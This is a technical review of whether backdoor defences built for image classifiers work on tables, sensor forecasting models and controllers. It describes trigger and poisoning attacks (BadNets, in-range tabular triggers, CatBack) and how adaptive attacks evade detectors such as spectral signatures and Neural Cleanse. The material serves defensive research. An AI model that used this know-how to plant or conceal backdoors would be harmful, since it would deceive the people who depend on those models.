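# Do backdoor defences built for image classifiers work on tables, sensor data and controllers?

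## Backdoors and the defences built for image classifiers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose when an input contains a trigger, which may be a visible mark, a faint pattern or a particular combination of values. The first demonstrations on neural networks appeared in 2017, and most research since then has dealt with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Researchers developed defences alongside the attacks and tested them mainly on handwritten digits, faces, traffic signs and small photographs of everyday objects. Models in finance, transport planning and weather forecasting take other kinds of input, such as table rows or sensor measurements.

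The standard example of a backdoor is a sticker on a stop sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector for US traffic signs on photographs that included stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom, labelled as speed limits. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. Its average accuracy on signs without a sticker was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered photographs. A buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have seen little wrong with its average accuracy, although accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. They also put a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

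Tables can carry backdoor triggers, just as images can. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) consider an applicant who wants to secure a loan by tampering with the model that predicts repayment. Suppose the model has learned to approve anyone whose loan amount, repayment term and length of employment are each the most common value in the lender's files. Each value looks normal on its own, but no honest applicant has all three together. This is an in-range trigger, one made only of values that occur in normal data. In experiments on four public data sets, including one of loans, Pleiter and colleagues found that such triggers worked almost every time in most cases, with no more than 3% of the training rows altered.

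A trigger is less clearly defined in a table than in an image, because it consists of the same feature values that the model is supposed to use, rather than something foreign to the input, like a sticker on a sign. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from the insurance business, adds that the values have to be realistic and that an attacker cannot change some of them. It concludes that the border between a backdoor and an attack without a trigger is not completely clear in such data.

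The target label is the answer that the attacker wants on triggered inputs ("speed limit" in one example, "will repay" in the other). The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered, measured over either the whole training set or a single class. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted a backdoor with 250 altered images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Those 250 images are 5% of one class and about half a per cent of the whole training set. Some detectors inspect one class at a time, so the 5% figure is the relevant one for them. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, therefore define a separate rate for each class.

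The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Guo and colleagues leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, because these would count as successes even in a model without a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants a high success rate and clean accuracy that doesn't arouse suspicion, while a defender wants to lower the success rate without losing clean accuracy. Both measures apply only to models that pick from a list of labels. For models that predict future values, *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far the forecast is from the true values on clean inputs and from the attacker's chosen pattern on triggered inputs.

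### What the defender holds

Some defenders train their own models on outside data, such as customer ratings or labels from crowd workers, to which an attacker has added altered samples. These defenders can inspect every sample, watch the training and examine the trained model. Others receive a finished model from a contractor or download one from a public repository. They can test it and, if they have the file, look inside it, but they never see its training data.

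This difference determines which defences a defender can use. Guo and colleagues point out that a defender can search the training set for poisoned samples only if they control the training, while both kinds of defender can check the model or incoming inputs. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, consider it very unlikely that an attacker who delivers a model will also hand over the poisoned samples.

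*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes a customer who sends a training set to a cloud service and gets back a trained model. The service may add any number of poisoned samples before training. The customer can't find these samples by searching the original file, because they were never in it.

A defender who receives a trained model has less evidence and also faces a stronger attacker. An attacker who trains the model can rewrite the training procedure or set the weights by hand, whereas one who only contaminates the data relies on someone else's training procedure to install the backdoor. Further training by the recipient may not remove the backdoor. In 2017, Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign detector on clean Swedish training data. The new model scored 74.9% on plain signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

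Defenders in the same position also differ in their resources. Only some have a small set of samples they know to be clean, and only some can read the values inside the network rather than just its outputs.

### Four families of defence

Defenders who hold the training data can look for outliers in a network's activations, the numbers that an inner layer computes for a given input. The network may give a stickered stop sign and a genuine speed-limit sign the same label, but it relies on different features for each, so their activations should differ. Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, takes all training samples with one label, finds the direction along which their activations vary most, and scores each sample by how far along that direction it lies. The defender then deletes the highest-scoring samples and retrains the network. This requires the labelled training set,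 a network trained on it, and an upper limit on how many samples an attacker could have altered. In the 2018 tests on CIFAR-10, the method removed many of the poisoned images, and often all of them. The same calculation on raw pixels failed to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look at the same activations and split each class into two groups. This gives two groups even when nobody has tampered with the data, so activation clustering needs a further test, such as whether one group is much smaller than the other. It requires the suspect training data and a network trained on them, but no trusted clean samples, and it returns the group of samples it flags as poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried it on digits and traffic signs. They also tried it on film reviews,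 with a fixed signature at the end of the text as the trigger, and they present that work as an initial exploration.

Trigger reconstruction examines a model after training. If one small sticker makes the model classify every sign as a speed limit, the smallest change that forces that answer can be no larger than the sticker, while forcing any other answer should take a much larger change. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) uses this difference to detect backdoors. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that moves inputs from all the other classes to that label, then looks for a label whose change replaces abnormally few pixels. The defender needs the model, correctly labelled samples and enough computing power to run the search once per label. Most labels must also be free of backdoors, because they provide the baseline for comparison. The method reports whether it found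 a backdoor and, if so, gives the target label and a reconstructed trigger, which may be somewhat smaller than the real one or look different from it. Defenders can use the reconstruction to filter inputs or patch the model.

Run-time input mixing checks each input as it arrives, without changing the model. STRIP, developed by Gao and colleagues, relies on the fact that the usual kind of trigger has to work on any input. When a clean picture of an 8 is blended with pictures of other digits, the predictions vary widely, even in a backdoored model. If the 8 carries the trigger, the prediction tends to stay at the target label whatever the other picture shows. STRIP makes many such blends from each incoming input and flags the input if the predictions hardly change. A flag is also, indirectly, a strong hint that the model has a backdoor. The method needs a few held-out clean samples and the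 model's outputs, but no access to the network's internals. In the 2019 tests on three image collections, with a threshold that rejected 1% of clean inputs, fewer than 1% of triggered inputs got through overall. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019), a successor, keeps the check on predictions but allows other ways of disturbing the input, so that the method can work on data other than images.

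Model repair does not require the defender to detect a backdoor first. Fine-pruning, the method of Liu and colleagues, relies on the observation that backdoors tend to occupy spare capacity in a network. The defender runs clean data through the model, removes the neurons that respond least, and briefly retrains the rest on clean data. The retraining matters because an attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor share neurons with normal behaviour. The method needs access to the model's internals and a clean data set, and it does not show whether the model had a backdoor. In the 2018 experiments, pruning alone, stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%, cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% on a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign detector. In the 2019 Neural Cleanse paper, Wang and colleagues reported that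 fine-pruning rapidly degraded one of their traffic-sign models.

Someone who has bought a finished model therefore cannot use spectral signatures or activation clustering. They can still use Neural Cleanse, STRIP and fine-pruning, all of which need some clean data. If the seller keeps the model on its own servers and lets the buyer see only its outputs, STRIP is the only one of these methods the buyer can use.

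All of these methods date from 2018 and 2019, and attacks have changed since. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, find that many of the classical data filters and reconstruction tools work against a patch that the attacker reuses from image to image, but are less effective when the trigger changes with each input or when the attacker has altered the model's weights directly. They also warn that defences for whole-image classification do not automatically carry over even to other image tasks, such as locating objects or outlining regions in a picture.

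### Tables, sensor records and controllers

Researchers have applied these defences to three other kinds of input. The first is tables, in which each row describes one case, such as a loan application, and the columns hold different types of data, such as amounts, counts and categories. The second is sensor data, which tracks several variables, called channels, over time, such as the traffic flow at each of a set of road detectors. Forecasting models use a recent stretch of this data to predict the next one. The third is the state that a controller reads before it chooses an action. The controller of a self-driving car, for example, may read the positions and speeds of the vehicles on the road and then choose an acceleration or a lane change. Each action affects the next state the controller reads.

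There is little published evidence on whether defences built for image classifiers work on tables, sensor data or controllers. In November 2025, *CatBack*, a paper on attacks against tabular models, reported only a few earlier works on backdoors in tables. Nguyen and colleagues describe their 2026 evaluation as the first systematic one for forecasting.

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse, considered whether defences built for image classifiers transfer to controllers. They put a backdoor into a controller that drives one car so as to dissolve traffic jams, using combinations of ordinary-looking speeds and positions as triggers. After surveying the available defences, including Neural Cleanse, STRIP and fine-pruning, they judged that porting such methods to sensor values is "not straight-forward as most of them use image-specific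 characteristics". They tested spectral signatures and activation clustering instead, because both look for outliers.

Both detectors need the data used to train the controller, which the defender may not have. In the traffic experiment, the backdoor enters when someone retrains a clean controller on a mixture of genuine and trigger data. A customer who receives only the retrained controller would not normally have that mixture, and so could not run either detector. That customer could use only the methods that Wang and colleagues considered too closely tied to images.

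They based this judgement on reading how the methods work, without running Neural Cleanse, STRIP or fine-pruning on the controller. Six years later Nguyen and colleagues, who had adapted and tested thirteen defences, wrote much the same about forecasting, where they consider direct transfer "often difficult".

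## What the defences take from images, and what other data lack

The defences rely on several properties of image classification. Neighbouring pixels are related, all pixels use the same scale, and no single pixel determines what the picture shows. Slight changes don't alter the correct label, so a stop sign is still recognisable after a little blurring. The model assigns each picture to one of several classes, often many, and each training picture is separate from the others. No defence needs all of these properties, so whether a defence can work on other data depends on which ones it uses.

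Pleiter and colleagues name four ways in which tables differ from images. Each column has its own distribution, so a value that is ordinary in one column may be absurd in another. Categories are often one-hot encoded, as a group of zeros with a single 1 for the category that applies, and any change has to leave exactly one 1 in the group. The columns have no spatial order. Some columns also affect the prediction far more than others, which they express as $\partial F/\partial x_j$, the rate at which the output changes with the column's value. They list these differences to explain why triggers are harder to design for tables, but the same differences constrain a defender who searches for a trigger. *CatBack* repeats the list and adds that features correlate more weakly in tables than in speech and images.

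### Triggers that sit in one place

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) detects, at run time, triggers that occupy one small, contiguous part of a picture and work on many pictures. It first uses Grad-CAM to find the regions that contributed most to the prediction. Grad-CAM turns the values in a network's last layers into a coarse heatmap of the image, and SentiNet keeps the area where the heat exceeds 15% of the maximum. This area may include harmless parts of the picture, such as the face behind a trigger patch. To remove them, SentiNet cuts the picture into segments along its edges and patterns, runs the network on each segment to find other likely classes, and subtracts the regions that support those classes.

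SentiNet then pastes the remaining region onto clean test images and counts how many switch to the suspicious label. A large region could change the labels just by covering the object, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's contents and records the network's confidence. If the region is a real trigger, it switches many labels, and the network's confidence stays high when noise of the same size replaces it.

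In the 2018 tests, SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful attacks on a face recogniser. On a backdoored road-sign detector it caught 114 of 134, and it wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean images. Chou and colleagues think the weaker result is likely due to a coarser heatmap, since Grad-CAM used a layer with a 12-by-12 grid in the sign detector and one with a 16-by-16 grid in the face recogniser. If they are right, even a modest loss of spatial detail weakens the method, and a table has no spatial detail. A defender could rank the columns of a loan application by influence, but the top three would not form a region with a boundary.

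Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) refine Neural Cleanse in *TABOR*, building even more of the picture's geometry into the method. They consider only triggers that are geometric shapes or common symbols in a corner of the image, because a trigger in the middle could hide the object. When they ran the Neural Cleanse search on traffic-sign models, it often returned false triggers that were very large, scattered over the picture or on top of the sign. TABOR adds a penalty for each of these faults. The penalty for scatter adds up the squared differences between neighbouring entries in the mask, a grid that marks which pixels the trigger covers.

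In a table, that penalty depends on the arbitrary order of the columns. For example, a trigger might use three of ten columns. If the three are side by side in the middle of the row, the mask switches between 0 and 1 twice, and the penalty is 2. If the same three columns are separated from one another and away from the ends, the mask switches six times and the penalty is 6, even though the data and the backdoor are the same.

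TABOR checks for triggers that cover the sign by setting the pixels under the mask to zero and testing whether the network now recognises the true object. In a picture, this paints a black area, which gives little information about what the rest of the picture shows. The same step causes a problem in a loan application or a traffic controller, because zero there does not mean "unknown". An income of zero describes an applicant with no income, and a speed of zero describes a stopped car.

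Sensor records have a natural order in time but usually not across channels, so neighbouring channels may have little to do with each other. In the forecasting attacks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the trigger fills a short stretch of time just before the forecast, by default on 30% of the channels, so it is compact in time but may be scattered across channels. The single-lane traffic controller in Wang and colleagues' experiments acts on only four numbers, the position and speed of its own car and of the car in front, so the idea of a compact region hardly applies.

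Image triggers are not always compact either. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) classes SentiNet as a method for triggers that stay the same from image to image, not for triggers that vary with the image or that people can't see. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) warns that WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, can defeat some defences in the family of Neural Cleanse and TABOR. If one of these methods fails on a table with a scattered trigger, the cause may be the type of trigger as much as the type of data.

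### The same search on a digit and a loan application

Neural Cleanse and TABOR describe a trigger by a mask $M$, which marks where the trigger goes, and a pattern $\Delta$, which supplies the new values. The altered input is

$$x' = x \odot (1 - M) + \Delta \odot M,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Where the mask is 0, the input stays as it was, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The search yields the smallest mask for each label, and Neural Cleanse then compares their sizes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the calculation. The anomaly index is the distance between the smallest mask size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of all the sizes from their median. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

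A 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and a 4 by 4 trigger covers 16 of them, or 2%. Suppose forcing any of the other nine labels takes between 80 and 120 pixels, the median over all ten labels is 100, and the median absolute deviation is 10. The index for the backdoored label is then (100 − 16) / (1.4826 × 10), or about 5.7, which gives the defender a clear warning.

A loan application might have ten columns, including age, income, loan amount and housing status. Changing one column changes 10% of the row, the same share as 78 pixels of the digit. A trigger that uses three columns covers 30%, equivalent to a block of about 15 by 15 pixels. Even a mask that replaces only one column covers a larger share of its input than the 4-by-4 patch does.

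Mask sizes in this row can only be whole numbers from 1 to 10, which also disrupts the comparison between labels. Suppose the lender sorts applicants into seven risk grades, and the smallest masks for these grades cover 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 columns. The median is 1. Four of the seven sizes equal the median, so the median absolute deviation is 0, and calculating the anomaly index requires dividing by zero. Neural Cleanse also assumes, as Jia and colleagues point out, that mask sizes for classes without a trigger follow a normal distribution, and a handful of small whole numbers fits that assumption poorly.

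In practice, the search lets mask entries take any value between 0 and 1, because it proceeds by small steps. This works for pixels because their brightness only runs from 0 to 255. A mask entry of 0.1 moves a pixel a tenth of the way towards the pattern, which changes it by at most 25.5. Income has no fixed maximum. With a mask entry of 0.1 and a pattern value of 1 million dollars, an income of 40,000 dollars becomes 136,000. With a mask entry of 0.001 and a pattern value of 100 million, it becomes about 140,000. The change is almost the same, but the mask entry is a hundred times smaller. The defender therefore has to choose a maximum for each column, and the size of the reconstructed trigger depends partly on that choice.

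The defender could ignore the mask and measure how far the values move, but a dollar of income and a year of age can't be added. Rescaling the columns makes the addition possible, but how much each column counts then depends on the scale. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of 40,000 dollars and a range of 1 million, while ages have a standard deviation of 15 years and a range of 60. An extra 40,000 dollars and an extra 15 years are equally large in standard deviations. As shares of the range, they are 0.04 and 0.25, so the change in age is about six times as large as the change in income. Either scale is defensible, and the choice could decide which label looks suspicious.

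A mask can also give a categorical feature, such as housing status, a value that no real applicant has. Suppose the row stores "owns", "rents" and "lives with family" as three numbers, so that an owner is (1, 0, 0). A mask of 0.5 on the first two numbers, with "rents" as the pattern, produces (0.5, 0.5, 0), which matches no applicant and no row in the training data. A mask of 1 on the second number alone produces (1, 1, 0), an applicant in two categories at once. The model will still return a prediction for either row, but that prediction is not evidence of what a real applicant could trigger. In the forest-cover data that Pleiter and colleagues used, 44 of the 54 features are categorical.

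This obstacle comes partly from the one-hot format, which requires exactly one value to be set. *CatBack* removes that rule by replacing each category with a single number based on how common it is, with 0 for the most common, and it keeps a lookup table for converting the numbers back. An attacker can then treat a category like any other number, and a defender searching for triggers could presumably do the same. But a number between two codes still matches no category, and categories that are about equally common get similar codes even if their meanings are unrelated.

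The method assumes that an input needs a large change before the model will assign it to a class without a backdoor. Pleiter and colleagues note that a single feature of an image carries little information, because much of it lies in the spatial relations between pixels. In a table, a column such as income means something by itself, and changing one influential column can be enough to force an answer even from a clean model. The assumption sometimes fails for images too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a case in which Neural Cleanse reconstructed a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. It also describes a reconstruction on the CIFAR-10 photographs that looked like an actual aeroplane, so the model classified it as one.

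### Disturbances that leave the answer alone

Some run-time checks disturb an input and test whether the prediction changes. TeCo, from a 2023 paper by Liu, Li and colleagues, applies 15 kinds of image corruption, such as added noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest severity at which the predicted label changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. Clean images tend to lose their label at similar severities across corruptions, while triggered images tend to keep it at high severity under some corruptions and lose it at low severity under others. The score is about 0.5 if the label changes at severity 3 for about half of the corruptions and at 4 for the rest, and about 2.5 if it changes at severity 1 for about half and never for the rest.

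TeCo needs only the predicted label and no clean data, so it is useful to someone who can't look inside the model. In the 2023 tests on five image collections and seven attacks, it outperformed the other run-time detectors compared. It also needs a set of corruptions with roughly comparable severities, which image researchers already had. There is no obvious equivalent for a loan application. Blurring averages neighbouring values, which in a row might mean averaging age and income. Noise can be added, but someone has to decide how much noise on income matches a given amount on years in a job. If the levels don't match, clean rows will also change label at very different severities, and TeCo will give them high scores.

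Many rows may also change label when slightly disturbed, even without a trigger. Pleiter and colleagues' best models were right only about 67% of the time on the loan data, against 95% or 96% on the forest-cover data. This low accuracy suggests that many loan applications lie close to the line between approval and refusal, though Pleiter and colleagues did not measure this.

STRIP, by Gao and colleagues, has a similar problem, because blending table rows can produce the same half-categories as a soft mask. NEO, another detector that Liu, Li and colleagues discuss, covers random areas of the picture with its dominant colour. A table row has no dominant colour. The nearest substitute is the most common value in each column, but some in-range triggers are made up of those values.

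Physical limits tie together the values in a controller's input, and Wang and colleagues had to respect these limits when they designed their triggers. A car's speed must stay within what vehicles reach on an open road, and the distance to the car in front must leave room for that car's length. When the traffic controller works properly, the gaps between cars are about 5 metres, so a disturbance that moves only one car forward by 6 metres puts it inside the next car. Even an average of two plausible sets of positions and speeds may be implausible. Time series tolerate some disturbance, such as a little noise in each measurement. But Nguyen and colleagues found in 2026 that STRIP and TeCo detected few backdoors in forecasting models, even with disturbances adapted to time series.

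### Classes and separate samples

Neural Cleanse depends on comparing many classes, with the majority serving as a baseline. With two classes there is no majority. Of the four public tables that Pleiter and colleagues attacked, two have only two classes, one has three and one has seven.

Other models have no classes. *BadEncoder* (2021) gives an example from image research, an encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers that other models can use. Neural Cleanse can't be applied to it directly because there are no labels to search for. Forecasting models return future values, and the traffic controller returns an acceleration. To run their detectors on the controller, Wang and colleagues sorted its training samples into two groups, acceleration and deceleration. These groups are a workable but coarse substitute for classes. The genuine samples in an image class all show the same kind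 of object, while the deceleration group ranges from a light touch on the brakes to the deceleration of 2.1 metres per second squared that a trigger caused in one experiment. An unusual sample is harder for a detector to find in such a mixed group.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering also need separate samples, so that the defender can remove the poisoned ones and keep the rest. This suits photographs and most tables, where one row usually describes one case. Forecasting models learn from overlapping stretches of one long record, so the same altered measurements appear in many training samples. A controller's samples are also linked, and consecutive states can be almost identical.

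### Speech and the other data types compared

Speech keeps much of the structure that image defences use. A spectrogram shows a recording as a picture, with time along one axis and pitch along the other. Neighbouring points are related, and all points share one scale. A little background noise rarely changes which word a listener hears. Speech recognisers also often choose from many words or speakers. One difference is that a word played backwards is usually no longer that word, while a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Speech is still similar enough to images that success on it, such as the 2018 fine-pruning result, is weak evidence that a defence will work on tables.

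| Property | Defences that use it | Speech | Tables | Sensor records | Controller states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger is a compact patch | SentiNet, TABOR | Often, as a short sound | No, column order is arbitrary | In time, not across channels | No |
| All values share one scale | Neural Cleanse, TABOR | Yes | No | Only if all channels measure the same thing | No, speeds and distances differ |
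| No single value decides the answer | Neural Cleanse, TABOR | Yes | Often not | Depends on the channels | Doubtful with only a few values |
| The answer survives a disturbance | STRIP, TeCo | Mostly | Not reliably | For small disturbances | Only within physical limits |
| There are many classes | Neural Cleanse, TABOR | Often | Often only two or three | None in forecasting | None if the action is a number |
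| Samples are separate | Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Usually | Usually | No, time windows overlap | No, each state follows from the last |
| The output is a class | Neural Cleanse, STRIP, TeCo, activation clustering | Usually | Usually | Not in forecasting | Not if the action is a number |

Tabular data most resembles images in the last two rows, which helps explain why spectral signatures and activation clustering are easier to try on it than SentiNet or TABOR. The entries for sensor records and controllers describe typical cases, with some exceptions. For instance, a classifier that sorts heart recordings into healthy and diseased takes sensor records as input, but it has separate samples and outputs a class.

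### Three kinds of failure

A defence may fail on new data because it **cannot run**. SentiNet needs a picture to cut into segments, so it cannot process a loan application, and Neural Cleanse needs labels, which an image encoder does not have. This failure is immediately obvious, and a defender can sometimes work around it, as Wang and colleagues did by splitting the controller's actions into two groups.

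In other cases a defence **runs, but its score doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor**. TABOR's penalty for scatter can be computed for a table row, but it changes when someone reorders the columns. Trigger size is also uninformative if the search finds a tiny "trigger" in every clean model. The defender may reject good models because of false alarms, or trust a bad one because its score happens to be low. When clean and backdoored models get the same scores, moving the threshold doesn't help, so the defender needs a different measure.

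Finally, a defence may **run and miss the backdoor**, even though its score responds to other backdoors in the same kind of data. *BadEncoder* tested Neural Cleanse on image classifiers built on a backdoored encoder, and every anomaly index was below the threshold of 2, although the method had caught other backdoors in image classifiers. A miss shows a defence's limits against one kind of attack, but the defence may still be worth using against cruder ones.

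A meaningless score and a miss can look the same in a single experiment, because the backdoor goes undetected in both. To tell them apart, the defender needs scores from clean models, to see what the method returns without a backdoor, and scores from a model with an easy trigger, such as a value far outside a column's normal range. Wang and colleagues compared their poisoned controller data with genuine data, but they chose all their triggers to lie close to genuine traffic, so their results don't show whether the two detectors would have caught an easy trigger in the same controller.

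Adapting a defence so that it runs on other data may not make it reliable. Pleiter and colleagues replaced the mask search with one for tables that tries the possible values of each column in turn. This search avoided fractional categories and didn't add quantities in different units, such as dollars and years, but its results for clean and backdoored models were often hard to tell apart.

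## Detecting poisoned rows in tables as outliers

A defender who has the training table can look for the poisoned rows instead of the trigger. Several studies have tried spectral signatures on tables, with very different results. The mathematics of the method explains much of the difference.

### How spectral signatures scores a row

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, they take the $n$ training samples with that label and record their activations in one of the later layers. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations of sample $x_i$, written as a list of numbers, and $\hat R$ their average over the class. The defender subtracts $\hat R$ from every list, stacks the results into a matrix, and computes the matrix's top right singular vector $v$. This is the direction along which the centred activations vary most. In the algorithm of Tran and colleagues, each sample's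 outlier score is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R) \cdot v\big)^2, \qquad \hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i),$$

which is its squared distance from the class average, measured only along $v$.

The defender then removes the highest-scoring samples from every class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples they think possible, and retrains the network. The margin allows for a few unusual clean samples that score higher than some poisoned ones, but it also means deleting more clean data. If the assumed limit is 250 poisoned images per class in CIFAR-10, the defender deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, a total of 3,750, to remove 250 poisoned images from one class. This did little harm in the 2018 tests, where the retrained networks still classified 92% to 93% of clean test images correctly.

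Poisoned samples stand out because training amplifies any feature that predicts the label, and the trigger predicts it on its own. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned pictures of planes to the bird class, the class average, a vector of length 78.8, moved by only 6.2. But the largest singular value, which measures the spread along $v$, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest was now 1,207, close to the old maximum, so the poisoned images had apparently added a new direction of variation stronger than any among the real birds.

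### How large a shift is enough

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of a class that is poisoned, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average activations of its clean and poisoned samples, and $\sigma^2$ an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. The two groups are separable if

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

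Clean and poisoned samples are "separable" if some cut-off distance along $v$ has less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples below it.

If 3% of a class is poisoned, the right-hand side is $200\sigma^2$, so the two averages must be about 14 standard deviations apart. The required distance falls to about 8 at 10% and rises to about 24 at 1%. Suppose 30 of a class's 1,000 rows are poisoned, and the clean and poisoned rows each have a standard deviation of 1 along $v$. If the averages are 14 standard deviations apart, clean rows score about 1.2 on average and poisoned rows about 190. The defender removes the 45 highest-scoring rows, which include all 30 poisoned rows and 15 clean ones.

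The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Its proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for data of any shape, so its bound is very loose. It guarantees that at most 3% of values lie more than 5.8 standard deviations from their average, but for bell-shaped data the distance is only 2.2. If the clean activations are bell-shaped and vary equally in all directions, a shift of 5 standard deviations puts nearly all 30 poisoned rows in the top 45. Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary, and their version for finite training sets replaces the 6 with a 10, which raises the required shift at 3% poisoning to about 18 standard deviations.

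Small shifts can defeat the method, because $v$ may then point in the wrong direction. The poisoned rows add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. With 3% of rows poisoned and a shift of 3 standard deviations, that is about a quarter of $\sigma^2$. If clean rows vary more in some other direction than the rows vary along this line, $v$ points in that direction instead, and the highest scores go to unusual but clean rows. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on trigger design, similarly says the method implicitly assumes that the shift is strong relative to the variance within the class.

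Classes that mix different kinds of samples are harder for this reason. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a "pets" class. The method removed every poisoned image from the merged class in all eight runs they list. But that class combined only two groups, and a class such as "harmless software" or "borrowers who repaid" may contain many.

These steps use only lists of activations, not pixel positions or column order, and they give the same scores if someone shuffles the numbers in every list in the same way. They also avoid adding dollars to years, because the network has already combined the columns into quantities that matter for its prediction. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same procedure to models that read source code.

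### Tests on tabular networks

Pleiter and colleagues tested spectral signatures on four large public tables: plots of land labelled by forest type (581,000 rows), the loan data (589,000 rows), HIGGS (11 million records of particle collisions) and a survey of the sky (100,000 objects). They used TabNet, a network designed for tables, and took the 64 activations that enter its last layer. They measured how strongly each row's activations correlated with the top singular vector and drew histograms with the poisoned rows marked.

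Pleiter and colleagues found spectral signatures the most successful of the three defences they tried. The poisoned and clean rows formed clearly distinct groups for triggers outside a column's normal range and for most in-range triggers, although the separation was less clear for the in-range trigger on the forest data. Their evidence is histograms in which the poisoned rows are marked, and a defender wouldn't have those marks. They don't report how many poisoned rows a fixed cut-off would remove, or how well a retrained model would resist the trigger.

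On HIGGS, the in-range trigger produced overlapping groups. Pleiter and colleagues explain that the trigger's values already led a clean model to predict the target label in most cases. The backdoored network therefore had little new to learn from the poisoned rows, and their activations stayed close to those of genuine rows in the target class. This failure is specific to data in which the trigger consists of meaningful values, such as three ordinary measurements that may be good evidence for a label. A yellow square on a stop sign doesn't lead a clean model to predict a speed limit.

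When Pleiter and colleagues simulated an attacker who anticipated the defence, most of the separation between poisoned and clean rows disappeared. Some remained on the forest data, but a class without poisoned rows had a similar histogram. A defender who didn't know the target label could have mistaken that class for the poisoned one.

Three members of that team, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, later developed the attack in *CatBack* (2026). Its trigger adds a shift to each row instead of inserting a fixed set of values, so poisoned rows differ from one another and stay within the normal range of each column. They tested it on five tables: the forest and HIGGS data, a census table used to predict income, a bank's marketing records and credit-card transactions. The defender in these tests knew the true poisoning rate and removed 1.5 times that share of rows, as in the original method.

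Tajalli and colleagues found that spectral signatures failed to detect or remove the poisoned rows in more than 75% of cases, though their introduction puts the figure at over 78%. They poisoned 2% of the training rows and chose what they believed were the least favourable settings for the attacker. They say that the defence failed even more often with other settings. The defence worked best on the marketing data, the smallest of the five tables. Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, a detector that examines correlations between activations, also missed the same attack.

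In most cases, the scores had the same distribution in the target class as in the other classes, so the defender could not tell which class to clean and removed the same number of rows from every class. Tajalli and colleagues report that this lowered accuracy on clean data. The same practice had barely lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Unequal class sizes, which CIFAR-10 doesn't have, cause a further problem. Only 492 of the 284,807 credit-card transactions, or about 0.2%, are fraudulent. If an attacker alters 2% of all rows and labels them as fraud, that class gains about 5,700 poisoned rows, more than eleven times the number of genuine frauds. Tran and colleagues' proof assumes that less than half of a class is poisoned. Here the genuine frauds would be the outliers, so a defender who deleted the highest-scoring rows could remove them and leave the backdoor in place.

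### Outlier tests on the rows themselves

Companies already use general outlier detectors to look for fraud and network intrusions. These detectors work directly on the rows, without a neural network. Isolation Forest picks a column at random, splits the rows at a random value in that column, and repeats this until each row is alone. Rows that end up alone after a few splits count as outliers. For example, if one person in a table earns 5 million dollars and everyone else earns less than 200,000, that person's row is easy to separate from the rest. DBSCAN groups rows that have many close neighbours and treats rows outside these groups as outliers.

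Tajalli and colleagues ran both on their poisoned tables. Isolation Forest flagged as many rows as they had poisoned, 520 in the census data and 9,296 in the forest data, but every flagged row was clean. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 10 poisoned rows in the census data and 186 in the forest data. The poisoned rows therefore looked more ordinary than the average clean row, which is consistent with a trigger designed to keep altered rows close to the most common values.

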